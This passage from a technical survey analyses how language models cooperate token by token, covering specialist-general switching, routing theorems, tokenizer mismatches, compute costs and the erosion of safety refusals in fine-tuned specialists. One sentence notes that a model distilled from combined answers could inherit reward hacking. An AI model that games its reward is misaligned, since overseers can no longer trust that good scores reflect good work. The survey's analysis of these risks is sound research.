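4. It keeps the specialist's tokens as long as the distance stays at or below a threshold. At the first position above it, the general model supplies the token, and the decoder discards the rest of the draft.
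5. The specialist starts a new draft from there.

The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the two models' probabilities, then takes the mean of the two models' KL divergences from that average. It is zero when the models agree and about 0.69 when they have no likely token in common. The decoder estimates it from each model's ten most likely tokens.

The main chemistry test used a threshold of 0.65, which tolerates strong disagreement between the models. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, the divergence is only 0.37, so the specialist still supplies the token. Even with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is only 0.64. The general model supplied about 3 to 5% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.2 for a broader set of chemistry questions because those questions depend more on reasoning.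 The method needs no training, but someone still has to judge what each kind of task requires.

The tests covered understanding and editing molecules (ChemCoTBench), nine areas of chemistry (ChemBench) and expert-level science questions (GPQA). One pair joined ChemDFM-R, a chemistry model with 14 billion weights, to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Another joined Chem-R, with 8 billion, to R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The specialists for biology and physics were TxGemma and Raman-1.7B, with about 2 billion weights each. All figures in the table are percentages. Those for ChemCoTBench are averages over three editing tasks and those for ChemBench over the nine areas, both calculated from the published scores.

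| Test | Specialist | General model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCoTBench editing, Qwen pair | 52.0 | 47.7 | 72.0 |
| ChemCoTBench editing, Llama pair | 72.3 | 57.0 | 74.3 |
| ChemBench, Qwen pair | 56.9 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| ChemBench, Llama pair | 31.9 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 15.3 | 23.6 | 37.5 |
| GPQA biology | 34.7 | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 61.6 | 70.9 |

The combination beats both of its members in every row, which choosing one model per test could not do. On ChemBench with the Qwen pair, even picking the better model for each of the nine areas would average 61.3%, which is below the combination's score. This is better evidence for switching within an answer than the FusionRoute experiment provides. Results on the eight molecule tasks, including those that test understanding, are less uniform. The Qwen combination beat both members on seven of them, but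 the Llama combination did so on only three and tied with the better member on two.

About 77% of the general model's interventions came in the first quarter of the reasoning, mostly when its confidence in its own choice was high. It supplied mainly ordinary reasoning words and only occasionally chemical terms. Nudging also relied on a few well-placed words.

Some of the gains come from only a few questions. The biology percentages for the general model and the combination match 10 and 12 right answers out of 19, so two questions account for the improvement. TxGemma's 34.7% is impossible with 19 questions, so either its test was different or the figure is wrong. In chemistry, both models scored below the 25% that guessing would give on questions with four options. Part of the jump to 37.5% may therefore come from finishing answers or formatting them as expected.

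The choice of threshold also casts doubt on the main result. Wang and colleagues ran the Qwen pair on the molecule tasks with six other thresholds between 0.56 and 0.66, and the scores rose and fell without a clear trend. Raising the threshold from 0.64 to 0.66, for example, cut the average number of errors in counting rings from 0.72 to 0.55, but also lowered similarity to the correct molecular scaffold from 0.88 to 0.74. The main result, at 0.65, equals or beats the other six on all eight tasks. Such a peak would be unlikely if the threshold had a smooth effect, so the main result was probably partly due to luck.

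Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the combination can beat both models. It assumes that the general model is never far from the ideal probabilities, and that the specialist is better within its field but far from the ideal elsewhere. Large disagreement between the two then means that the specialist is outside its field. These assumptions are hard to satisfy at the threshold they used most. Since the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, a threshold of 0.65 meets the theorem's conditions only if the general model's divergence from the ideal stays below about 0.0007 at every token, and a specialist could hardly improve on a model that accurate. At a threshold of 0.2, the permitted divergence is 0.05, which is more plausible but still hard to achieve at every token.

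The comparison includes no single models other than the two members of each pair. The specialists are fine-tuned, so the method did beat some fine-tuned chemistry models, but these were much smaller than the general models that assisted them. Applying Chem-R's training recipe to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would show whether one model can learn both the chemistry and the reasoning. Nobody has reported that comparison for these pairs, and Wang and colleagues did not test whole-answer selection or FusionRoute on the same questions.

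## Why choosing among fixed models can fail

The chemistry pairs did better together than either model alone, but this isn't guaranteed. Xiong and colleagues prove that a router which can only choose between its experts' next tokens may lose about half the available reward, even when some sequence of choices would have earned nearly all of it.

### How small losses add up

The analysis starts from the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a way to express the difference in value between two policies in terms of differences between their individual steps.

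An ideal writer could finish any partial answer in the best possible way. The score lost at a token is the best final score this writer could reach before the token, minus the best it could reach after it. If the best possible final score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the token loses 0.2. According to the lemma, a system's total shortfall from the ideal is the sum of the average losses at its tokens. For example, if an answer could have scored 0.9 at the start but ends at 0.5, the losses at its tokens add up to 0.4.

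A tiny loss per token matters in a long answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average loss of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.4 over 400 tokens. To keep the total loss below 0.1 at that length, the average must be below 0.00025 per token.

The averages cover the text that the system itself writes, including its mistakes. After an early mistake, the system has to continue from text that the ideal writer would never have produced, and any further losses count in full. The system therefore has to choose well after its own mistakes as well as after well-written openings.

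### A good next token after every opening

Xiong and colleagues' main condition, the global coverage assumption, is that for every prompt and every possible partial answer, at least one expert has a next token that adds no more than a small amount Δ to the loss on average. If a router always picks such an expert, then by the lemma the total loss over T tokens is at most T × Δ.

Global coverage is a much stronger condition than the coverage best-of-N needs, which concerns only how often one model writes good complete answers to a prompt. It requires some expert to be able to continue well from every partial answer, including those that several models wrote together. If the mathematics expert starts a derivation and the instruction expert interrupts it with a friendly remark, some expert must still be able to continue well, even though none of them may have trained on similar text.

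Adding experts helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection did so for 99.87%. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so adding better models to a pool may not fix the problem.

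Even when one of the models is right, the selection method may still choose a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, because the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both papers measured final answers rather than single tokens, so they test the assumption only indirectly.

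### Nine tokens and two models

Collab can fail even with perfect global coverage. Xiong and colleagues show this with two models that never write the same next token. Suppose an answer has nine tokens. Each of the first three scores 1 if it matches what model A would write, and each of the last six scores 1 if it matches what model B would write. For example, A might be good at stating a legal rule and B at applying it.

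The best answer uses A for the first three tokens and B for the next six, and earns 9. One of the two models always has the best next token, so Δ is zero. But Collab's rule estimates the reward of each model's token by assuming that the same model writes the rest of the answer. A alone would earn 3 and B alone would earn 6, so the rule picks B. It picks B again at the second and third tokens, and the answer earns 6.

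The rule loses a third of the reward however long the answer is. (In one sentence, Xiong and colleagues have the best policy change models at the halfway point, but their rewards and totals fit a change after the first third.)

The failure comes from how the rule scores the candidates. Suppose the decoder also considers what would happen if A wrote the next token and B wrote the rest. At the first token, this combination earns 1 for A's token, nothing for B's next two and 6 for the last six, or 7 in total. The table shows the reward still to come at each point:

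| Next token | A writes it and the rest | B writes it and the rest | A writes it, B writes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With the last column included, the decoder picks A three times, because 7 is more than 6, then switches to B and earns all 9.

Barreto and colleagues' generalised policy improvement already works this way, valuing every action under every old policy. The main formula of Chakraborty and colleagues takes the maximum over all tokens and all models. Read literally, it includes the missing combination, but their algorithm leaves it out. Including it would take more compute. With ten proposals per model, the algorithm needs 20 forecasts per token for two models and 30 for three, while the fuller rule needs 40 and 90.

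The counterexample also simplifies Collab by letting each model propose only one token. If A's token were among B's ten proposals, the algorithm would score it with B's continuation and find the 7. Whether that happens in practice depends on how different the models are.

### What the repair cannot fix

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, studied both kinds of rule for agents that learn from several imperfect experts. "Max-following" follows the expert with the highest value at each step. Their alternative looks one step ahead and estimates how much the best expert could earn from there. With exact values, both rules do at least as well as every single expert, as generalised policy improvement does. The paper also constructs one problem in which only max-following finds the best result and another in which only the alternative does.

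Each forecast assumes that a single expert will finish the answer, but the system will choose again at the next step. In one of their examples, each of two experts scores 1/2 alone, one switch between them scores 3/4, and two switches score 1. A forecast that ignores further switches can miss the best plan. Suppose a four-token answer scores 1 if the models alternate as A, B, A, B, 0.5 if B writes all of it, and 0 otherwise. Starting with A has a forecast score of 0 whichever model is assumed to finish, so even the repaired rule starts with B and ends with 0.5.

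*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where choosing among fixed policies loses nearly all the available reward. Only one of the three policies has any value at the starting point, and it collects a tiny reward and then nothing. The best plan earns reward for almost the whole episode, but its first step looks useless if any one policy is followed afterwards. In another of the paper's examples, exact values lead to nearly the full reward, but an arbitrarily small error in them at the first step leads to none.

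### A good sequence that the router cannot find

Xiong and colleagues prove that a better scoring rule cannot solve the problem even when given one generous kind of information. At every step, their router receives the prompt, the text so far and the exact value of every possible next token, assuming that the ideal writer finishes the answer. The router then chooses an expert, and that expert's token goes into the answer.

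The theorem replaces global coverage with two weaker, more plausible conditions. Some sequence of expert choices must achieve almost the maximum reward, and wherever a nearly perfect answer is still possible, some expert must offer a next token that loses very little reward. The conditions allow all the experts to fail after an opening that has already lost too much.

Take three experts and an answer of 20 tokens, each worth up to 1. The construction works as follows:

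1. Any expert's first token earns slightly less than 1. From the second token to the tenth, every expert's token earns 1.
2. One hidden sequence of ten choices, such as A, C, C, B and so on, is the good one. If the router has followed it exactly, the experts' tokens continue to earn 1 until the end.
3. After any other sequence, the experts' eleventh token earns slightly less than 1, and all their later tokens earn nothing.

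While the router makes the ten choices that matter, the values it receives don't depend on which sequence is the good one, because the ideal writer could still rescue every opening with a token that no expert proposes. The router therefore has to choose blindly among 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. With n experts and T tokens, there are n^(T/2) sequences.

For any router, even one that chooses at random, at least one of these sequences has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of being chosen. If that sequence is the good one, the router earns about 11 on average, while the right choices would earn almost 20. For 400 tokens, the number of sequences has 96 digits and the router earns about 201. In general, no router of this kind can guarantee more than T/2 + 2.

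The construction is consistent with the coverage conditions because of two slight losses, at the first and eleventh tokens. Together they put the answer just below the level at which those conditions apply, so the experts can fail from the twelfth token on. The printed proof swaps the good sequence with the others in places, but correcting this does not change the result.

### How far the theorem reaches

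The theorem describes a worst case in which the hidden sequence is arbitrary, and there is no evidence that real writing tasks look like this. In real text, the expert that handled one equation well will usually handle the next one well too, and a router can learn such patterns. Sending each prompt to the expert for its subject would have beaten the fine-tuned model on the published benchmark scores, so choosing among fixed models does not always fail.

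The formula n^(T/2) also holds only if the experts propose different tokens at every step. Real experts agree at most positions, so there are fewer distinct sequences, but there may still be too many to try. Three experts that disagree at only ten positions in the first half of a long answer again produce 59,049 openings.

Another assumption is that the models are deterministic, so an expert always writes the same token after the same text. This fits the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, whose decoder always took the most likely token, but it fits Collab less well, because Collab considers ten tokens from each model. In this construction, after a single token that is no expert's first choice, every later token earns a reward of 1 again, including the experts' own. One such token among the ten proposals would be enough to avoid the failure.

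The benchmark results are consistent with the theorem but do not confirm it. FusionRoute scored below the fine-tuned model when it could only switch between models. But the router in that test had completed only the first stage of training, while the fine-tuned model had completed both. An imperfect router would also produce such a gap, even if good choices were easy to find.

### Whether looking ahead would help

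The theorem's router has information about what an ideal writer could do next, but not about what its own experts would do. Collab does forecast what the experts would do, but its forecasts help little in the 20-token example. If one expert writes everything from the second token on, the forecast is about 11 for every choice, unless the hidden sequence names the same expert each time. The fuller rule, which tries every expert's token with every expert's continuation, can determine the last two of the ten choices, but this leaves thousands of possible sequences for the first eight.

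Botta, Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a single model in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025). The task is to write a string of D zeros and ones with an even sum. The model picks all but the last digit at random, then adds whichever last digit makes the sum odd, unless the earlier digits match a hidden string. Finding the hidden string takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to the model, or about a million for 21 digits. Partial attempts don't help, because the model picks every digit before the last at random, whatever the hidden string is.

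*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) restates a known "no free lunch" theorem for a learner that can simulate freely, trying any action from any situation. In the worst case, matching the best policy in a given class can still take a number of trials that grows like A^H, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. The paper also shows that some classes of policies are far easier to learn, such as those where each policy departs from a default action in only one situation. A router that is allowed to change experts only a few times might be easier to train for the same reason, though the paper's results do not cover language models.

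The problem would be easy with the right kind of look-ahead. Botta and colleagues consider a perfect check for whether an opening can still lead to a valid string. The decoder tests each possible digit and keeps one that passes, so 21 digits take at most 42 checks. Similarly, a router choosing among three experts ten times would need at most 30 checks if it could test whether its experts can still finish well from a given opening. That test depends on what the pool can still achieve with the best future choices. The theorem instead uses the ideal writer's value, and Collab estimates the value of each model working alone.

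Like Collab's forecasts, this value would have to be estimated in practice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the errors build up. The decoder should write the letters *a* and *b* equally often, but the scorer overrates by 10% every opening that ends in *a*. A text of 400 letters then contains about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200. Even with this small error, the distance between the intended and actual distributions over whole texts grows with the square root of the length, until the two barely overlap.

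In another example, the score for each token arrives one token late, so it can't guide the current choice but does show whether the previous one was a mistake. This suggests letting the decoder delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that their method, which sometimes steps back at random, keeps a broad class of scoring errors from growing with length. In tests that included generating Python test cases, it also followed the intended distribution better than simpler samplers.

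Stepping back helps only if the scorer detects a mistake soon after it happens. In the theorem's construction, the first sign of trouble appears after all ten choices, and it does not show which of them was wrong. Practical search methods limit computation by ignoring most of the possibilities. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), for example, describes a tree search for a single model that deletes heavily explored openings after each finished attempt, to steer later attempts towards different plans. The search still worked with a weaker step scorer. This is encouraging for ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step often looks wrong, but it does not solve the problem of a hidden sequence.

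### Writing a token that no expert proposes

The values given to the theorem's router show that a better token exists, but the router cannot output it. FusionRoute removes this restriction by adding logits from the router, which can give such a token the highest total.

Xiong and colleagues also give a guarantee for this version. It limits the loss to

T × Q_max × Δ.

Q_max is the largest possible value. Δ is now the average total variation distance between the system's next-token probabilities and the ideal ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of tokens. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an answer has 400 tokens, a distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 4, which guarantees nothing. The limit is informative only when the distance is below 0.0025.

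The guarantee therefore assumes that training can teach the router whatever the experts lack, rather than assuming global coverage, which requires a suitable expert to already exist for every situation. Xiong and colleagues argue that training the router is easier than training a whole model for the task, because the router only needs to correct its expert's mistakes. This is plausible when the experts are good, but the paper does not prove it.

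A fine-tuned model avoids the theorem's limit in the same way, because it can learn to give any token a high probability, whether or not the experts propose it. But it needs data from the target task, either good answers to imitate or a reliable reward for its own attempts.

Good answers are more useful for fine-tuning a model than for training a pure router. In the construction, the ideal writer opens with a token that no expert proposes. A fine-tuned model can learn to write that token, but the answer doesn't show a router which experts to follow, because none of them would have written it. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues consider it unreliable to train a pure router on good answers alone. The router would instead need answers that the experts had written together, with a score for each combination.

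Fine-tuning with rewards alone also has a search problem, because a hidden string is as hard to find by reinforcement learning as by routing. The fine-tuned model in the FusionRoute experiment avoided this problem because its training data covered the same three subjects as the benchmarks. Someone who wants legally accurate answers would first have to collect legal examples or find a scorer that recognises legal errors.

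Where such data is scarce, choosing can be the better option. Hussing and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm. Each experiment combined two policies from earlier tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate, to attempt a related new task, such as pushing the box. A system that learned to follow the more valuable policy was never worse than the better of the two, and it sometimes completed tasks that neither could. It also improved more than fine-tuning did with the same number of practice episodes.

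Hussing and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake their method when substantially more resources are available, because their method can only choose among what the old policies already do. It also required training, since the system had to practise the new task to learn how much reward each old policy would get there.

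## Different vocabularies, long answers and the cost per answer

The theorems about switching assume that all the models use the same set of tokens. Models from different developers usually do not, because each developer builds its own vocabulary.

### One word, different tokens

*Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Llama", which one model may split into "Lla" and "ma" and another into "Ll" and "ama". A decoder cannot simply average the two models' next-token probabilities, because "Lla" may not be in the second model's vocabulary.

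How often two models split words differently depends on the pair. Hao and colleagues found that about 90% of common English words are a single token. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, compared how pairs of models split 5,000 common English words. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split more than 99% of them identically. Pairs drawn from InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 split only 40 to 60% identically.

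The main experiments on switching avoided this difficulty. Chakraborty and colleagues built each of Collab's seven pairs from two models derived from the same base model, either Mistral-7B or Qwen2-7B. Xiong and colleagues describe FusionRoute as suitable for models of different kinds, but it adds the router's logits to an expert's, which requires a shared vocabulary. They tested it only within the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families.

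### How a misplaced token spoils a long answer

Suppose two models are generating the name "Sofia" together. One splits it into the tokens "So" and "fia", while the other has a single token for the whole name. If the decoder picks "So", the second model has to continue from there. In its training text, the name almost always appeared as one token, so "So" was hardly ever followed by the rest of the name, and the model's probabilities for the next token are unreliable.

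Yun and colleagues give an example in which Sofia and Tess each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and the task is to find the probability that neither number is the square of the other. UniTE, an earlier method that averages the models' probabilities at every token, wrote "SofÃa" in its first sentence, and both models then continued from text containing the stray character. When the name came up again, the output broke down into a string of "Ã"s and never reached an answer.

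Combining models can also introduce errors that look like ordinary reasoning. InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 each correctly worked out that 99² + 99 + 1 is 9,901. When combined using GaC, another earlier method, they made an algebra mistake and answered 10,000.

Such errors are less likely in short answers. If one token in a thousand ruined the answer, a five-token answer would fail about 0.5% of the time and a 500-token answer 39% of the time. The measured results follow this pattern. When InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 answered multiple-choice questions directly, UniTE scored half a point above the better model on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general knowledge questions. When the models reasoned step by step first, it scored 3.5 points below the better model. On MATH500, where solutions are long, UniTE scored 59.6%, compared with 74.8% for the better model alone.

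### Combining only where it is safe and useful

The method of Yun and colleagues, SAFE, lets one model do most of the writing and combines the models at selected tokens:

1. The model with the best average score drafts five tokens.
2. Each of the other models splits the draft into its own tokens and reads it in a single pass.
3. The decoder looks for the first position where combining is both safe and useful. It is safe if the text before that position ends at a token boundary for every model. It is useful if the average of the models' probabilities might favour a different token from the drafted one.
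4. At that position, the decoder averages the probabilities and inserts the winning token. The drafting model continues from there. If there is no such position, the decoder keeps all five tokens.

If the drafting model splits "Incorrect" into "Inc", "orr" and "ect", and another model has one token for the word, the decoder can combine the models before "Inc" or after "ect" but not in between. The decoder may still choose the first piece of a word, but the drafting model then generates the rest alone.

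The decoder can often skip calculating the full average because simpler checks show that averaging would not change the drafted token. It keeps the token if all the other models also rank it first, or if its average probability is above one half. For example, if two models give a token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, its average is 0.55, so no other token can average more than 0.45.

Differences in vocabulary can also split the probability of one word among several tokens. Suppose the average probabilities are 0.35 for "Correct", 0.30 for "Inc" and 0.25 for "Incorrect". "Correct" would win, although the two tokens for the opposite word total 0.55. When no token averages at least 0.5, SAFE therefore adds the probability of longer tokens to that of the shorter token they start with, which raises "Inc" to 0.55. This slightly raised the MATH500 score for one pair, from 76.6% to 77.4%.

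Yun and colleagues tested SAFE on MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Redux, school science questions and a set of reasoning puzzles. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the five benchmarks. The column for the best model per benchmark is calculated from the published scores and shows the accuracy of using a lookup table to choose a model for each benchmark. The last two columns give the share of tokens at which SAFE combined the models.

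| Models | Best model per benchmark | UniTE, every token | UniTE with SAFE | Tokens combined, MATH500 | Tokens combined, MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, Qwen2.5 | 83.2 | 75.1 | 84.2 | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 83.6 | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| InternLM3, EXAONE 3.5 | 83.0 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| All three | 83.2 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 4.1% | 16.2% |

Most of SAFE's improvement over UniTE came from avoiding damage. Compared with the lookup table, SAFE gained 0.1 to 1.8 points. GaC, which combines models only when the main model's top probability is below one half, also avoided most of the damage. With SAFE added, GaC scored 1.2 points higher on MATH500 (six problems out of 500) than the better of InternLM3 and Qwen2.5, while combining 0.7% of tokens.

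These models were also well matched, because Yun and colleagues kept only the 15 puzzle types on which the models performed similarly. In a test with two 32-billion-weight models, they reported MMLU-Redux results with and without nine subjects in which Qwen2.5 was more than ten points better than EXAONE 3.5. The combination narrowly beat Qwen2.5 alone when those subjects were excluded (85.11% to 85.06%), but lost when they were included (83.79% to 84.54%). This is a serious limitation when tasks vary widely, because a pool of specialists will have large gaps in skill on almost every task. Yun and colleagues did not test reasoning models, whose answers are often much longer than the 2,048 tokens allowed here.

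### Combining whole words

Another solution is to combine models only at the ends of words, where differences in vocabulary matter less. In *AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026), each model proposes a span of one to three words. A model continues to the next word only if its most likely first token leads the runner-up by at least 0.7 in probability. Every model then scores every proposed span by its average log-probability per token, and the decoder adds the span with the best average score across models.

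Span length depends on the task. On short factual questions from Natural Questions, 80% of rounds produced a single word. In German-to-English translation, 46% produced three words. One translated sentence began with the spans "Singapore", "is generally a" and "very safe place".

The main experiment combined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The translation score is spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

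| Test | Mistral | Llama | AdaFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.1 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 83.5 | 80.1 | 90.2 |
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| GSM8K | 61.7 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| English to German | 30.0 | 31.3 | 39.8 |
| German to English | 40.6 | 41.8 | 45.3 |

AdaFuse beats both models on every test except GSM8K, where Mistral is almost 20 points weaker than Llama. Cui and colleagues also scored 90.25% on GSM8K with the two strongest of their four models. But Qwen3-8B alone scored 89.99%, so adding the second model gained only three or four correct answers out of 1,319. The large gains are on tasks with short outputs, and the experiments capped the total text at 512 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long answers.

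Hao and colleagues also use words as units, but leave out models whose probabilities differ too much from the others' at a given word. They reason that there is usually one right answer and many different wrong ones, so models that give the same answer are probably right. With three models of similar strength, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics datasets from 82.1% for the best single model to 83.4%. The rule is less suitable for a pool of specialists. If only the chemistry model assigns a high probability to the right word, the decoder may discard its probabilities as outliers.

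### The cost of a 200-token answer

One measure of the computation needed to generate an answer is the number of passes, where one pass means running a model on one new token. A fine-tuned model needs about 200 passes to write 200 tokens. This count leaves out reading the prompt and running reward models, so it understates the computation used by methods that score many candidates.

Collab's result depends on how far the decoder continues each candidate before scoring it. Chakraborty and colleagues define the forecast as the reward of the finished answer, but give no separate length limit for these continuations. Xiong and colleagues describe Collab as generating "a few more tokens" after each candidate.

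If every continuation runs to the end of the answer, the first token requires 199 further tokens for each of 20 candidates, the second requires 198, and so on. The total is

20 × (199 + 198 + ... + 1) = 398,000 passes,

plus 400 for the two models' proposals. Doubling the length of the answer roughly quadruples this total. If the decoder looks only five tokens ahead, it needs 20 × 5 × 200 = 20,000 passes, plus the same 400. That is far cheaper, but the reward model then has to judge unfinished answers, as in ARGS.

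The table compares this with other methods. The models in each row are the same size, except in the Nudging row, where a model with 7 billion weights guides one with 70 billion.

| Method | Passes | Cost relative to a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 200 | 1 |
| Nudging | 200 large, about 320 small | about 1.15 |
| Mixing the logits of two models | 400 | 2 |
| FusionRoute with three experts | 400 to 800 | 2 to 4 |
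| Best-of-16 | 3,200 | 16 |
| Collab, looking five tokens ahead | 20,400 | about 100 |
| Collab, continuing to the end | 398,400 | about 2,000 |

Nudging adds little computation because the guide changes only about a tenth of the tokens. If the guide steps in 20 times during a 200-token answer and drafts 16 tokens each time, it needs 320 passes, each using a tenth as much computation as a pass of the large model. This adds about 16% to the computation, close to the 15% of extra running time that Fei and colleagues report when both models store their earlier calculations.

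FusionRoute runs the router and one expert at each token. But when the router switches to an expert, that expert must first process the tokens generated since it last ran, so in the worst case the router and all three experts process the whole answer. Xiong and colleagues call the method efficient but give no running times.

Software can affect running time as much as the number of passes does. Fei and colleagues timed three methods on 100 GSM8K questions without storing earlier calculations, so each call to a model reprocessed the whole text. Nudging took 286 seconds, averaging the models' probabilities took 3,026, and proxy-tuning took 5,330. Based on the number of passes, proxy-tuning a 70-billion-weight model with two 7-billion-weight models should take only about 20% more computation than running the large model alone.

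Combining models can also require more hardware, even when it doesn't slow down answers. Yun and colleagues found that SAFE wrote answers about as fast as a single model, because only one model drafts and the others check five tokens at once. However, each model occupied its own GPU. Cui and colleagues estimate that a model with about 8 billion weights needs roughly 30 gigabytes of memory, so a router and three experts of that size would occupy about 120 gigabytes, even when idle.

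### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

The break-even point, after which fine-tuning is cheaper than a decoding method, is

number of answers = training cost / extra cost per answer.

Training on a token takes about as much computation as three passes, because working out the changes to the weights takes roughly twice as much as reading the text. Xiong and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model on 300,000 supervised examples and 100,000 preference pairs, or 500,000 texts in all. If the texts average 500 tokens, training takes the equivalent of 750 million passes. DPO also runs a frozen copy of the starting model on the preference pairs, which adds 100 million. A small run on 10,000 preference pairs would take about 40 million passes by the same calculation.

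| Method | Extra passes per answer | Break-even, large run | Break-even, small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 30 | 28 million answers | 1.3 million |
| Mixing two models | 200 | 4.3 million | 200,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 3,000 | 283,000 | 13,000 |
| Collab, five tokens ahead | 20,200 | 42,000 | 2,000 |
| Collab, to the end | 398,200 | 2,100 | 100 |

FusionRoute is not in the table because its router needs the same training as the fine-tuned model. It therefore saves nothing on training and costs more from the first answer, so it is worth using only if its answers are better.

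The break-even points could be much higher or lower. A GPU can process thousands of training tokens at once but has to generate each answer one token at a time, so training on a token takes less GPU time than generating one, which favours fine-tuning. But developers rarely get a training recipe right at the first attempt. If finding the recipe took ten times the compute of the final run, as Lambert suggests it can for general-purpose models, the break-even points would be about ten times higher.

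Measured times give a similar result. If both methods run on the same rented hardware, the hourly price cancels out of the formula, so GPU-hours are enough to compare them. Lee, Cho and Park used 8.95 GPU-hours to train their model, which takes preferences from the prompt. Amulet, which strengthens an instruction at every token, added 92 milliseconds per token to ordinary prompting, or about 18 seconds for 200 tokens. If Amulet ran on one comparable GPU, its added time would exceed the training time after about 1,750 answers. The threshold is higher for larger models. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. A decoding method that added a minute of GPU time to each answer would reach that total after about 700,000 answers.

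### A thousand preferences with few questions each

Suppose a service has 1,000 users with different preferences, and each asks 50 questions. A small training run for every user would take 40 billion passes in total. Best-of-16 would add 150 million passes for all 50,000 answers, and Collab with the short look-ahead would add about 1 billion. Even with full continuations, Collab would add 20 billion, half as many as training would take.

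This comparison depends on how often each preference is used. The number of users doesn't affect it, because doubling the users doubles the compute for both approaches. A small training run would take less compute than best-of-16 only after a user had asked about 13,000 questions, but it would take less than Collab with full continuations after only about 100.

Training one model for all the users spreads the training compute across them. A single large run would take 850 million passes, slightly fewer than Collab with the short look-ahead but still many more than best-of-16. The shared model could also serve a new user without further training if that user's preference resembled those in the training data.

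Decoding methods also require setup. Best-of-N and Collab need a reward for each preference, which someone has to train or specify. A reward model that reads the preference as text, like the one in PAD, avoids training a thousand reward models, but a fair comparison would then have to include the work of training that model.

### Access to probabilities and weights

Chakraborty and colleagues give as a reason to prefer decoding methods that people who use a model through a commercial service may be unable to change its weights. But Collab needs each model's most likely next tokens, the probabilities for its KL penalty, and the ability to continue text that another model wrote. A service that keeps its weights private may not provide these. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for AdaFuse and limit the method to open or fully accessible models.

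Methods that work only with text, such as best-of-N, are easier to use. Nudging needs the top token's probability from the base model, but only text from the guide. The guide could therefore be a commercial model if the service supports continuing a partly written answer.

A developer with open weights can use either fine-tuning or token-level cooperation. Limited access is therefore a reason to choose token-level cooperation mainly when a service provides probabilities but not fine-tuning, or when the developer's hardware can run the models but not train them.

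### Training on the combined answers

A developer can also use a slow decoding method for a while and then fine-tune one model on the answers it produced. Suppose Collab, looking five tokens ahead, generates 10,000 answers in 204 million passes. Supervised training on those answers takes about 15 million more if each text has 500 tokens. If users had asked for the answers anyway, only the training is extra computation, and the new model saves that many passes after about 750 further answers. It also needs no reward model and only one set of weights in memory.

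The model can learn from the probabilities behind the answers as well as from the text. Hao and colleagues describe earlier work in which Wan and colleagues trained one model on the probabilities of several models. The makers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 used a related approach to distill their separate experts into one model.

Those developers distilled individual experts, not the output of a method that switches between them. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a model on Collab's answers, so it is unknown how much of the gain from switching would carry over to such a model. The model could also learn Collab's mistakes, including any reward hacking. Filtering the answers with a different scorer before training would catch some of these mistakes.

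## Safety behaviour in models specialised for other tasks

When a specialised model helps to write an answer, its weaknesses affect the answer as well as its skills. Developers train general chat models to refuse to help with serious harm. Further training on code, mathematics or medicine can weaken those refusals, even when the new data are harmless. If a decoding method could restore the refusals without damaging the specialist skill, developers would not have to repeat safety training for every specialised model.

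### How much the specialists lose

In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three public models for code, mathematics and medicine, each a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They asked each model about 4,700 harmful questions from four datasets. Another language model judged the answers, and the unsafe rate is the share it judged unsafe. They measured usefulness as the share of correct answers on standard tests, such as HumanEval for code and MedQA for medicine.

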